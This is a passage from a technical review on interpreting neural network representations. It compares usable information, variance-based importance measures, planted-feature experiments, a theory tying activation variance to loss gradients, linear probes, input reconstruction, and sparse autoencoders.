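Here H_𝒱(Y) is the lowest average −log₂(probability given to the correct label) that any predictor in the family can reach without seeing T, and H_𝒱(Y|T) is the lowest average any of them can reach when given T. If the family contains every possible function, usable information equals mutual information.

Usable information can increase with depth. Suppose two units each output 0 or 1 independently with equal probability, and the label is 1 if their outputs differ. The pair determines the label, so their mutual information is 1 bit. But logistic regression on the pair can do no better than give each label a probability of 1/2, so the label information it can use is 0 bits. Adding a layer with the units ReLU(h₁ + h₂) and ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − 1) maps the four input pairs to (0, 0), (1, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1). The first unit minus twice the second now equals the label.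 Usable label information has risen from 0 to 1 bit, while information about the input has fallen from 2 bits to 1.5, because two of the pairs now share a vector.

*Data Checklist* (2024) notes that this is consistent with the data processing inequality, because the added layer makes existing information easier to use without creating any. Itoh's deep layers instead keep the label information but put it in a form that the class-mean rule can hardly use.

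Unlike mutual information, usable information also depends on which variable is predicted from which. Lampinen and colleagues' "variance explained" measures how well the feature predicts the hidden vectors, whereas a linear probe predicts the feature from the hidden vectors. This is why the label in the brightness example could explain so little of the variance and still be readable from the hidden vectors.

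In *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) studied nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet. They trained linear decoders to reconstruct a patch of a layer's input from the layer's output for that patch, and measured the share of variance recovered on new images. In seven of the nine networks, this share fell from about 100% in the first layer to between 10% and 40% in the last, counting only layers whose filters cover more than one position.

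The recovered share depended less consistently on depth than on the number of directions in which the input patches varied, relative to the number of output channels. Linear decoders recovered nearly everything from layers with enough channels for those directions, however deep the layers were. Larger, nonlinear decoders recovered more from the layers with too few channels, so the linear figures are lower limits on what those layers retain. The measure also gives more weight to high-variance directions than mutual information does, so a layer can score well while losing a feature that varies little.

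## Whether high-variance features are the important ones

If a feature's variance reflects its importance to the network, it matters less when a decoder misses a low-variance feature. Researchers have tried to infer importance from several kinds of variance, and the simplest case is inferring the importance of the inputs themselves.

### Scoring inputs by how their weights move

de Sá's method, VIANN, is the earlier example of a score based on the variance of weights over training. It computes that variance with Welford's update, which does not need to store the history. For each weight the program keeps a running mean m and a running sum of squared deviations M, which starts at 0. After the n-th pass through the training data, when the weight has the value w, it computes

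δ = w − m

new m = m + δ/n

new M = M + δ · (w − new m)

After N passes, the variance of the weight is M/(N − 1).

Suppose a weight is 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 after three passes. The first pass sets m to 0.2 and leaves M at 0. The second gives m = 0.35 and M = 0.045, and the third gives m = 0.5 and M = 0.18. The variance is 0.18/2 = 0.09, and multiplying it by the final weight of 0.8 gives 0.072. VIANN adds up these products for each input, then rescales the sums so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

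Multiplying by the final weight keeps the score low for inputs that the network doesn't need. Weight decay may shrink their weights from random starting values towards zero, which counts as variance, but the final weights are then close to zero. The first pass adds no variance, because M is still 0 after it whatever the starting weight was.

In tests of shallow and deep networks on several well-known classification and regression problems, the scores correlated strongly with those from random forests, which are models that combine many decision trees. The random forest scores are also estimates of how much each input matters, so the agreement shows that the two methods rank inputs similarly, but not that either ranking is right.

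The score depends on how the network reached its weights as well as on what it computes. If training resumes from a finished network, the weights hardly move, and the rescaling stretches their small differences to fill the range from 0 to 1. The score also depends on units. If a dataset records a length in centimetres instead of metres, the network needs weights a hundredth as large to compute the same thing, so inputs need a common scale before their scores are comparable.

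VIANN does not use hidden or output vectors, so Itoh's citation of it does not support interpreting output variance as feature information.

### Dividing the output variance among the inputs

Variance-based sensitivity analysis does use the variance of the output. Its two main measures are the Sobol indices. The first-order index is the measure from the first section, the share of the output variance that one input explains by itself. The total index is the share that remains, on average, when every other input is known:

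total index of xⱼ = E[Var(y | all inputs except xⱼ)] / Var(y)

In the earlier example, written here as y = 3a + b with independent inputs of variance 1, the first-order index of a is 0.9. Fixing b leaves 9 of the output's variance of 10, so the total index of a is also 0.9. Both indices of b are 0.1.

First-order and total indices differ when inputs act in combination. Suppose y is 1 if an odd number of four random bits are 1, and 0 otherwise. Knowing one bit leaves the average output at 1/2, so every first-order index is 0. But even if we know three bits, the fourth still determines y, so every total index is 1. Someone who looked only at the first-order indices would wrongly conclude that none of the bits matters.

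Neither index is evidence that a larger output variance means more information. Both are fractions of Var(y), so they stay the same if all the outputs shrink to a tenth of their size.

Correlated inputs make the shares harder to interpret. If a and b have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of 3a + b rises to 13, and the indices become:

| | a | b | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent, first-order | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
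| Independent, total | 0.90 | 0.10 | 1.00 |
| Correlation 0.5, first-order | 0.94 | 0.48 | 1.42 |
| Correlation 0.5, total | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.58 |

The first-order index of b rises to 0.48 because b now carries information about a. The total indices fall because each input is partly predictable from the other. Neighbouring pixels in a photograph are strongly correlated, so this problem arises routinely in image classification.

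Gao, Stevens and colleagues (2022), in *Lazy Estimation of Variable Importance for Large Neural Networks*, compare two ways of measuring an input's importance by removing it. One is to retrain the model without the input. In a linear model where the input has coefficient β and variance σ², and its correlation with the other input is ρ, this raises the squared error by

β²(1 − ρ²)σ²

In the example, retraining without *a* raises the error by 9 × 0.75 = 6.75, which is also the numerator of *a*'s total index. Keeping the trained model and replacing *a* with its mean raises the error by β²σ² = 9. As the correlation between *a* and *b* approaches 1, retraining without *a* barely raises the error because *b* can take its place, but replacing *a* in the old model still raises it by 9.

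Gao and colleagues point out that replacement measures how much a given model relies on an input better than it measures how much the input matters for the prediction task. Retraining measures importance to the task but requires a new model for every input. They approximate retraining by adjusting the trained network's weights with a single regression for each input.

### Two planted features

We usually don't know which features a hidden layer contains or what each one is for. Lampinen and colleagues avoided this problem in their 2024 experiments by choosing the features themselves. Their basic network had four hidden layers of 256, 128, 64 and 64 leaky ReLU units, and its inputs were lists of a few dozen zeros and ones. It learned to output an easy feature, the value of a single bit, and a hard one, whether four other bits had an odd sum. The main experiments repeated the easy feature's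 bit in four positions. The remaining bits were noise.

They matched the two features as closely as they could. Each feature was 1 for half of the inputs, independently of the other, and was predicted from the last hidden layer by its own linear classifier. They trained the network on 4,096 examples for up to 500,000 passes, until it predicted both features perfectly on new inputs. So from the last hidden layer onwards, the network used both features in the same way and with equal accuracy.

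Even so, the easy feature explained about ten times as much of that layer's variance as the hard one. It had an advantage from the start, since a linear probe could decode it from the last hidden layer of an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. Its variance also kept growing long after accuracy on it was perfect, when more variance could not improve that accuracy. It grew particularly while accuracy on the hard feature was improving fastest.

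Lampinen and colleagues changed the order in which a network learned an easy and a hard feature to see whether that order caused the gap in the variance they explained. When the network learned the hard feature first, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still explained more variance.

Another possible cause is that a network can compute a hard feature in several ways. To work out whether exactly one of two bits is 1, it can check for "at least one, but not both", or it can check for "the first without the second" and "the second without the first" and combine the results. These methods produce different intermediate values, and the final answer alone does not account for all the variance in those values.

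To include the intermediate values, they measured the variance explained by all 16 patterns of the four relevant bits. The gap remained when the network learned both features together, but it disappeared, and sometimes slightly reversed, when the network learned the hard feature first. However, the patterns also capture traces of the raw bits unrelated to computing the answer. Even in an untrained network, the patterns explained more variance than the easy feature did, so the comparison probably exaggerates how much variance goes into computing the hard feature.

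Features rarer in the data also explained less variance than common ones of equal difficulty. Part of this effect follows from how variance is calculated. If a fraction p of the inputs has the feature, and the mean hidden vectors of the inputs with and without it are a distance d apart, the variance between the two groups is p(1 − p)d². For the same distance, a feature present in 10% of the inputs explains 0.09/0.25 = 36% as much variance as one present in half. A low share of variance therefore doesn't have to mean that the groups are closer together.

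Deeper networks had larger gaps in explained variance between the easy and the hard feature, while width made little difference. In transformers, features that came earlier in the output explained more variance. In convolutional networks without shortcut connections, an object's colour explained more variance than its shape. In residual networks, shape explained more, although they too learned colour first. When the images contained two other objects that the network had to ignore, colour and texture explained more variance than shape in the residual networks. A feature's variance is therefore not a reliable sign of how easy it was to learn, either.

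### Changing and removing the planted features

Regression shows which part of the hidden vectors correlates with a feature, but not whether the outputs depend on that part. To test this, Lampinen and colleagues took the average activity when each feature was present and subtracted the average when it was absent. They then added or subtracted multiples of this difference in the last hidden layer.

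A large enough change to the hidden vectors along one feature's direction reversed the network's answer about that feature on every test input and left its answer about the other feature alone. The hard feature, which had low variance, therefore controlled its output as fully as the easy, high-variance one. Only an extremely large change along the hard feature's direction affected the answer about the easy feature. Reversing the answer about the hard feature took a smaller change than reversing the answer about the easy one, because the hidden vectors for the hard feature's two values lay closer together.

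By contrast, when the layer was reduced to its top two principal components, the directions with the most variance, accuracy was still perfect on the easy feature but at chance on the hard one. The hard feature needed at least four components. Removing the top components instead lowered accuracy on the easy feature first. For each additional easy feature that a network learned, the hard one appeared about one component later.

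Lampinen and colleagues trained new classifiers on the hidden vectors to predict a label that both features predicted equally well. When both were strong predictors, the new classifiers relied mainly on the easy feature. A feature's share of the variance can therefore affect how much a later classifier relies on it, even if the original network uses both features equally well.

In their 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues argue that giving every direction equal weight, regardless of its variance, would not solve the problem. The network has two outputs, so only two directions in its last hidden layer can affect them. Much of the variation in the other directions is noise, and an equal-weight method would mostly measure that noise.

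Interventions don't fully solve this problem either, because researchers have to choose what to intervene on. They often use directions found by principal component analysis or by sparse autoencoders, which learn to reconstruct hidden vectors and so favour features with high variance. Researchers can then confirm that the chosen feature affects the output but miss another that also does. Lampinen and colleagues give the extreme case of homomorphic encryption, which lets a computer calculate with encrypted data without decrypting it. Every step can be correct even though the features aren't obvious from the stored numbers.

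### The same function with opposite variances

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) shows by construction that networks that compute the same function can give a feature different amounts of variance. Suppose a layer has ten units and carries two independent features of equal variance. In version A, nine units each output the first feature and one outputs the second. Version B swaps these numbers. The next layer can average the nine copies, so it can recover the same two values from either version.

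The first feature accounts for 90% of the variance in version A and 10% in version B. The network's outputs give no reason to prefer either version. If variance reflects importance in trained networks, something in training must cause this.

### A theory that ties variance to the loss

Ziyin, Chuang and colleagues (2024), in *Formation of Representations in Neural Networks*, propose such a process. Consider a layer that computes the sums u = Wh from the activations h below it. For each training example, let g be the negative gradient of the loss with respect to u. It shows how strongly, and in which direction, a small change in u would lower the loss. The theory concerns two matrices,

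H = E[u uᵀ] and G = E[g gᵀ]

where E is the average over the training examples. For any direction in the layer, H gives the average squared activity, which is the variance if the mean is zero. G gives the average squared sensitivity of the loss to a small change. The theory predicts that H is proportional to G, so the directions that vary most are those to which the loss is most sensitive. The full hypothesis says that both are also proportional to WWᵀ, and that the corresponding three matrices for h are proportional to one another.

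The argument follows H during training with weight decay of strength γ and learning rate η. An update on one example changes the weights by η(ghᵀ − γW). If H has stopped changing on average, then

0 = z(E[g uᵀ] + E[u gᵀ]) + ηz²G − 2γH

where z is the average squared length of h. The first term comes from learning. The second comes from the noise in the updates, which spreads the activity out, and the third from weight decay, which shrinks it.

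At a minimum of the loss, including the weight-decay penalty, the average update is zero. That makes the learning term equal to 2zγWWᵀ. If WWᵀ has stopped changing as well, zG = γ²WWᵀ. Substituting both gives

H = [z²(2 + ηγ) / (2γ²)] · G

so H is a constant multiple of G.

If the loss is completely insensitive to a direction, that direction therefore has no activity. In the earlier example of a layer with one unit for brightness and one for the label, training on the label alone would eliminate the brightness unit's variation, leaving only variance related to the label. If all six matrices align as in the full hypothesis, every surviving direction has the same variance. Ziyin and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, the full hypothesis is equivalent to neural collapse in a classifier that fits its labels exactly.

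### How far the conditions hold

The theorem requires weight decay, training that has settled, and activations and gradients whose lengths barely differ between examples. In the proof, training has settled when the average update is zero and matrices such as WWᵀ have stopped changing on average. Both conditions can hold exactly only if every update is zero. Ziyin and colleagues acknowledge this and note that stochastic gradient descent generally doesn't reach this state, which they regard as a main reason why real networks depart from the theory.

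In the exact case, every update is zero, so ghᵀ = γW for every example. The matrix ghᵀ is a column times a row, so its rank is at most 1, and W's must be too. Useful layers almost always have a higher rank, so the theorem can apply to them only approximately. It takes experiments to find out how good the approximation is.

Weak weight decay causes another problem. With γ = 0.0001 and z = 1, the constant in front of G is about 100 million. Ziyin and colleagues suggest that training may take impractically long to reach such a large ratio.

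Their experiments measure alignment by the correlation between the entries of two matrices, which is 1 if the matrices are proportional. They first subtract the means and scale the vectors to equal length. In an 18-layer residual network trained on CIFAR-10, the correlations in the final fully connected layers exceeded 0.7 early in training and kept rising. In fully connected networks trained on artificial regression tasks, stronger weight decay always improved alignment, and later layers aligned better than earlier ones. Alignment was weaker in the convolutional layers of a network trained without labels.

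They also trained a six-layer transformer on web text and compared the variance along each principal direction with the corresponding squared gradient. In the later layers, the two were roughly proportional. In the second layer, the variance grew with the square of the squared gradient. In the first layer it grew with the cube, so doubling the squared gradient went with eight times the variance. Ranking those directions by variance could still give the right order of importance, but variance greatly exaggerated the differences between them.

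The correlation measure has a weakness too, because a few high-variance directions can determine the result. Suppose only two of a layer's 64 units vary, with variances of 10 and 1, and the squared gradients of the loss with respect to them are 10 and 0. The loss doesn't respond to the second unit, contrary to the theory, but the correlation between the two matrices is still 0.995. A high score is therefore weak evidence that the theory holds for low-variance features, which are the focus of the planted-feature experiments.

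### Where the two accounts conflict

The planted-feature results differ from what the theory predicts for the last hidden layer. The loss depends on that layer only through the two outputs, so it can be sensitive to at most two directions. If variance matched sensitivity, the layer's activations would vary only in those directions. But in the network with one easy and one hard feature, the easy feature occupied the first two principal components and the hard one appeared in the third.

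The relative variances of the two features also conflict with the theory. Suppose the network is equally confident about both, and the easy feature has ten times the variance. The hidden vectors for its two values are then √10, or about 3.2, times as far apart as those for the hard feature, so its output weights must be about 3.2 times smaller to give the same confidence. A small change of fixed size along the easy feature's direction therefore has about 3.2 times less effect on its output, or ten times less when squared.

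The theory requires the squared gradient for the easy feature to be ten times larger, not ten times smaller. The gradient also depends on how far each output is from its correct value, so the theory could still hold if the typical error were ten times as large on the easy feature as on the hard one. That is unlikely, because the network learned the easy feature first. The intervention experiment is also evidence against the theory, since a smaller change was enough to reverse the answer about the hard feature.

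The two accounts also use different notions of importance. Lampinen and colleagues treat the features as equally important because the network has to output both. For Ziyin and colleagues, a feature's importance is how much a small change along it affects the loss. Once a network makes its predictions with high confidence, small changes along a feature hardly affect the loss, even if removing that feature would reduce accuracy to chance.

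The planted-feature networks also did not meet the theorem's conditions. The basic network trained on the full dataset at every step, which removes the random noise between updates, and its listed settings do not include weight decay. The results show that variance can fail to reflect importance in a network that has learned its task perfectly, but they do not refute the theorem, because the proof gives no reason to expect alignment in such a network.

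Evidence from other training settings is mixed. In the 2025 follow-up, Lampinen and colleagues say that the biases generally persist with weight decay and with various optimisers. This suggests that weight decay alone doesn't remove them, although they don't report the gradient matrices needed to test alignment. In the 2024 experiments, dropout, which adds noise, could remove or reverse the bias in networks trained with Adam and several other optimisers, but only at the end of training, as one would expect if both noise and a settled network are necessary. With plain stochastic gradient descent, the easy feature kept its advantage even with dropout.

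### An experiment that could decide

The most direct test would be to train the planted-feature network in small batches, with several strengths of weight decay, until H, G and the weight matrices stopped changing. Repeating the runs with full batches would show whether the noise from small batches makes a difference.

The test should use new inputs to measure each feature's variance in the last hidden layer and the squared gradient along the same direction. It should also measure how much variance lies outside the two directions that affect the outputs. Reporting these figures separately would avoid the weakness of the correlation score. Removing each feature from the hidden vectors would show how much accuracy depends on it.

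If the theory is right, enough noise and weight decay should make the ratio of variance to squared gradient the same for both features and push the variance in other directions toward zero. If the full hypothesis holds, the easy and hard features should also have equal variance in the end. The bias in the original experiments would then come from how those networks trained.

If the ratios still differ after training has settled, the theory fails for this network. If the ratios match but the variance and the squared gradient both remain larger for the easy feature, the theory is right about the loss, but variance is still a poor guide to which features the network needs, because removing either feature would reduce the network to chance on the corresponding output.

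## What probes and reconstruction recover from intermediate layers

The most direct way to test whether a layer has kept a feature is to try to read it from the hidden vectors. A linear probe tests for one named feature at a time, while reconstruction is an attempt to recover the whole input.

### How to probe a layer

Suppose a researcher wants to know whether a layer carries the shape of the object in an image. The researcher passes labelled images through the trained network, leaves its weights unchanged and records the layer's hidden vector h for each image. A single linear layer then learns to predict the shape from h, using

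probability of shape k = e^(wₖ · h + bₖ) / Σⱼ e^(wⱼ · h + bⱼ)

where wₖ and bₖ are the probe's weights and bias for shape k. The result is the probe's accuracy on images it did not train on. Training a new probe for every layer gives a curve of accuracy against depth, like those that revealed the tunnel effect.

Smoothing can make a probe fail just by shrinking the activations. If a unit outputs 2 for cats and 0 for dogs, a probe needs a weight of about 4.6 on it to give every correct label a probability of 99%. If all activations shrink to a thousandth of their size, the weight has to be about 4,600. The probe may never reach that value if it trains only briefly or with a penalty on large weights. Dividing each unit's activations by their standard deviation before training the probe avoids the problem.

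Probe accuracy also needs baselines. Comparison with a probe on the raw input shows whether the network has made the feature easier or harder to read. Comparison with a probe on an untrained copy of the network shows how much of the accuracy comes from the architecture and the random weights. A probe trained on shuffled labels should do no better than guessing on new images, though it may do far better on its training images, because a linear probe on 1,000 units, for example, can usually fit any two-class labelling of 1,000 images.

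A stricter control gives each object one random label, which stays the same in all its photographs. If a probe predicts these labels for new photographs of those objects, it has learned to recognise them individually. It could then predict a real feature correctly by memorising which objects have it.

A linear probe's failure shows only that the feature is not linearly readable. For example, a linear probe can't read the earlier label that is 1 when the outputs of two units differ, but a probe with a hidden layer could. However, a probe with enough layers could also learn to work out an object's shape from the raw pixels, so its success would reveal little about what the network had done.

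*How deep is deep enough?* (Schilling, Metzner and colleagues, 2019) argues that a probe's accuracy depends partly on the added classifier. It proposes a score that needs no training, which standardises the units and compares the average distance within classes with the average distance between them. Shuffled labels score 0 and perfectly separated classes score −1. However, the score depends on all the units together, so if one unit in a thousand carries the label and the others vary independently of it, the score is close to 0 even though a probe could read every label.

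### Features that the task does not need

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, generated images of objects in ten shapes, ten textures and ten colours. They trained AlexNet and a 50-layer residual network to classify the images by shape, texture or colour, while the other two features varied independently. They then used linear probes to read all three features from the upper layers. Each probe chose among seven values, so chance accuracy was 14.3%.

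The baseline from untrained networks was high. Before any training, probes on AlexNet's last convolutional layer identified colour perfectly, and shape and texture above chance. In a second dataset, small copies of one letter formed a large version of another. Probes on the same untrained layer identified the small letter or the large one with more than 60% accuracy, against 4.3% for guessing. Accuracy fell through the fully connected layers that followed. Hermann and Lampinen had narrowed these layers to 29 or 95 units, which may explain part of the drop.

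Training made the feature the network had to classify easier to decode, unless it was already perfectly decodable. The other features became harder to decode than in the untrained network, and harder still in deeper layers, but accuracy stayed above chance. Without the untrained baseline, one could mistake this remaining accuracy for something the network had learned.

Training can make a feature harder to decode even when that feature predicts the label. In an AlexNet trained on data where shape and colour each predicted the label perfectly, colour could be decoded almost perfectly, but shape was harder to decode from two of the layers than it had been before training.

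A feature can become easier to read even when nothing in training refers to it. Schilling and colleagues trained a deep belief network, which learns to model its inputs without labels, on MNIST. The ten digits moved apart over about the first 30 layers, by their separability score, and then slowly began to mix again.

Similarity scores can be misleading about which features a network has lost. In *Deeper Interpretability of Deep Networks* (2018), Xu, Zhan and colleagues trained a 10-layer residual network to recognise 2,000 computer-generated faces. For two of the faces, they made 10,000 random variations of shape and 10,000 of skin texture at each of five viewpoints, and compared the hidden vectors just before the output layer. Images from the same viewpoint had similar vectors when shape varied, but viewpoint made no visible difference when texture varied. They concluded that the network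 had kept viewpoint for shape but discarded it for texture.

Another explanation is that the texture variations moved the hidden vectors further than the shape variations did. The texture variations lowered the network's accuracy by about 55%, while the shape variations did not lower it. Suppose viewpoint contributes a variance of 1 to the hidden vectors, and the random variations contribute 4 in one set of images and 100 in another. Two images from the same viewpoint then have an average correlation of about 0.2 in the first set and 0.01 in the second, even though viewpoint has the same effect in both. Training a linear probe to predict viewpoint would show whether the hidden vectors still encoded it.

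### Rebuilding the input

Researchers reconstruct inputs from a layer by training a second network, the decoder g, on pairs of hidden vectors h and images x. They train it to minimise the squared error ‖x − g(h)‖², then test it on the hidden vectors of new images. The ideal output is the average of all the images that could have produced h, weighted by how common they are, so the decoder fills in typical values for details that h doesn't determine.

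This prior knowledge can make the hidden vector seem to retain more of the input than it does. A decoder that ignores the hidden vector and always outputs the average MNIST image has a squared error of 0.067 per pixel, compared with 0.112 for a black image, a 40% reduction without any information about the input. A decoder that receives only the class label would do better. Both are useful baselines.

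Some decoders assign a probability to every possible image, which makes it possible to subtract the prior knowledge. If q(x) is the probability from a model that sees no hidden vector, and q(x|h) the probability from one that does, an estimate of the information in the layer is

I(X;T) ≈ average of −log₂ q(x) − average of −log₂ q(x|h)

The decoder and the model of q(x) both capture what images usually look like, so this shared information largely cancels in the mutual information estimate. A poor decoder makes the estimate too low, and a poor model of q(x) makes it too high. *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?* (2020) used PixelCNN++ decoders to estimate the mutual information between a residual network's layers and its input images.

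### How much noise a layer ignores

A decoder can sometimes recover a pixel that the network gives zero weight. *Quantification and Analysis of Layer-wise and Pixel-wise Information Discarding* (Ma, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a pixel in a white wall, whose colour a decoder can infer from the neighbouring pixels. Conversely, if a layer only adds up all the pixels, every pixel affects the sum, but no decoder can recover the individual pixels from it.

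Ma and colleagues, who belong to Quanshi Zhang's research group, therefore use two measures. The first, computational information discarding, adds independent Gaussian noise to the pixels of one image. The noise on pixel i has a standard deviation of σᵢ, and an optimiser makes the noise as large as possible while the hidden vector stays almost the same:

maximise Σᵢ log σᵢ, subject to E‖h(x + noise) − h(x)‖² ≈ β · δ²

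Here δ² is the layer's sensitivity to tiny noise of equal size on every pixel, and β is a small constant (0.00015 in the main experiments). The information discarded about pixel i is log σᵢ plus a constant.

If a layer has a single output, 4x₁ + x₂, the second pixel can vary with noise four times as large as the first, so the layer discards 2 bits more about it. Dividing both weights by 10 doesn't change this, because δ² falls along with the change in the output. The measure is therefore unaffected by harmless rescaling, unlike V. Ma and colleagues confirmed this in an image classifier by dividing the weights of one layer by 4 and multiplying those of the next by 4. This changed several gradient-based measures of pixel importance but not theirs.

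The drawback of dividing by δ² is that, for small noise, any layer that responds equally to every pixel gets the lowest possible score, including one that only adds up the pixels. The measure therefore shows how selectively a layer responds to the pixels, not how much of the image can be recovered from that layer.

Their second measure, reconstruction uncertainty, assesses recovery by how much each pixel varies when a decoder rebuilds images from the hidden vectors of noisy images. All comparisons used the same decoder design, and other designs gave similar values.

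Among networks trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of birds, the deeper ones generally discarded more information by both measures. In a residual network, the first measure rose steadily from block to block. Ma and colleagues show in their slides that the layers discarded more information about the background than about the object. The decoders rebuilt edges better than textures and colours.

In *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks* (2019), an earlier version of the study, Ma and colleagues checked their method by inserting into several residual networks a block that forced the signal through eight channels, with no shortcut around it. Discarding rose sharply at that block, as expected. The first measure also gave similar values for networks trained to classify images and networks trained to reproduce them. Reproducing an image requires all its pixels, so much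 of the measured discarding may come from the architecture rather than the task.

The same group had already applied the idea to text in *Towards a Deep and Unified Understanding of Deep Neural Models in NLP* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2019). They added noise to the vectors of single words in four models trained to classify sentences as positive or negative. In one example, the 12-layer language model BERT first became insensitive to filler words such as "to" and "it". In its last layers it also became insensitive to "enough", but it still responded to "charm" and "memorable". An LSTM, a network that reads a sentence word by word, became insensitive to "memorable", even though that word matters for the classification. BERT's accuracy was 93%, and the LSTM's was 85%.

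One sentence can only illustrate the method. This version also did not fix how far the hidden vector could move at each layer. Ma and colleagues later criticised this because it makes layers hard to compare. In both versions, "discarded" means the layer hardly responds to a change, though a tiny difference may remain, as the injectivity theorem for language models implies.

### Middle layers of language models

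Language models learn to predict the next token, but people also use their hidden vectors for other tasks, such as grouping texts by topic. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer of several models on 32 such tasks. In nearly every task, an intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average improvement ranged from 2% to 16%, and the best layer was often near the middle.

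To explain this, they compared seven measures of a layer's quality. Several use the entropy formula again, but pᵢ is now the share of the vectors' total squared length that lies along the i-th principal direction. The result measures how evenly the vectors spread across directions. Four equal shares give 2 bits, while shares of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% give 0.24 bits.

| Measure | What it describes |
|---|---|
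| Prompt entropy | Spread of the token vectors within one text |
| Dataset entropy | Spread of the mean vectors of many texts |
| Effective rank | Number of directions in use |
| Curvature | Average change of direction from one token to the next |
| InfoNCE | Ease of matching two slightly altered copies of a text |
| LiDAR | Spread between texts relative to the spread between altered copies |
| DiME | Alignment of true pairs of copies compared with random pairs |

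In Pythia-410M, which has 24 layers, all the measures were strongly related to task performance, especially DiME, curvature and InfoNCE. But any two quantities that change smoothly with depth tend to be related across 24 layers, so these relationships are weak evidence that a measure captures what makes a layer useful.

Prompt entropy dropped sharply in Pythia's middle layers, which suggests that these layers perform well because they compress their input. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, traced the drop largely to a single token. In many models, the vector of the first token, a marker for the beginning of the text, suddenly becomes hundreds or thousands of times as long as the others. *A Single Layer to Explain Them All* (2026) finds that this happens within one layer. If M is the squared length of that vector and R the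 total squared length of the rest, the leading direction's share is at least

p₁ ≥ M / (M + R)

A set of 100 token vectors that all have length 1 and are perpendicular to each other has an entropy of 6.6 bits. Adding a first token of length 1,000 raises p₁ to 0.9999 and lowers the entropy to about 0.002 bits, although the other 100 vectors are as different from each other as before. Entropy can therefore fall without the model losing or merging anything in the text.

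Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues confirmed the cause in Llama 3 8B by removing one component's contribution to the first token in the first layer. The token's vector stayed within twice the length of the others, and the entropy remained at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02.

Linear probes trained on every layer of several models were most accurate between 25% and 75% of the way through the network, where they outperformed probes on early and late layers by 10% to 20%. By contrast, the perplexity of text predictions fell from over 10,000 in the early layers to between 10 and 25 at the last layer.

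However, each probe was trained on its own layer, whereas the prediction test used the logit lens, which applies the model's final output layer to every hidden vector. That output layer was trained only on vectors from the last hidden layer, so this mismatch may explain some of the poor results at earlier layers.

Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues suggest that compression helps the probes. Compression and the probes' best results occur at similar depths, but a better test would be to probe the altered models, which no longer have the first token's huge activations. In the DNA model Evo, compression begins at layer 11, but *Cross-Species Antimicrobial Resistance Prediction from Genomic Foundation Models* (2026) recommends the layer before, layer 10. That fits poorly with the idea that compression makes a layer useful.

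In four of the five vision transformers that Skean and colleagues tested on ImageNet, accuracy rose all the way to the last layer instead of peaking in the middle. The exception, AIM, predicts the patches of an image one after another, much as a language model predicts tokens. Skean and colleagues conclude that this kind of training causes the middle peak. But the five models also differ in other ways, and one of the four was trained on labelled photographs, which makes ImageNet close to its original task.

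### Features that explained variance misses

A probe can only test for a feature that someone has thought of. To find unknown features, researchers often use principal components or sparse autoencoders. A sparse autoencoder approximates each hidden vector as a sum of a few learned directions dₖ,

ĥ = b + Σₖ aₖdₖ

where the strengths aₖ are zero or positive and mostly zero. A common form of training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ Σₖ aₖ, where λ sets the penalty on using many directions. Researchers often judge the result by its explained variance,

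1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − μ‖²

where μ is the mean hidden vector.

In the earlier example of a layer with one unit for brightness and one for the label, an autoencoder that reproduces only the brightness explains 99% of the variance and loses every label. The penalty makes such omissions more likely. Suppose the learned directions are perpendicular and have length 1, and a feature has strength t along one of them. The best value of aₖ is then t − λ/2, or zero if t is below λ/2. With λ = 1, the autoencoder drops any feature of strength 0.4, however much the network's output depends on it.

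Analyzing only the top principal components carries the same risk. Xu and colleagues traced the features of a face through the first six components of the layer they studied, which together explained only 26% to 30% of its variance. Their analysis could not detect a feature confined to the remaining components. In the planted-feature networks, the hard feature was confined to components below the top two.

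In a 2024 post, *SAE reconstruction errors are (empirically) pathological*, Wes Gurnee replaced hidden vectors in GPT-2 Small with their reconstructions from sparse autoencoders, and in a second run with random vectors at the same distance from the originals. Both replacements had the same explained variance, but the reconstructions raised the model's loss roughly 2 to 4.5 times as much as the random vectors did, depending on the layer. The autoencoders' errors therefore fell disproportionately in directions that affect the model's predictions. Training one probe on the reconstruction ĥ and another on the error h − ĥ would show whether an autoencoder missed a particular feature.
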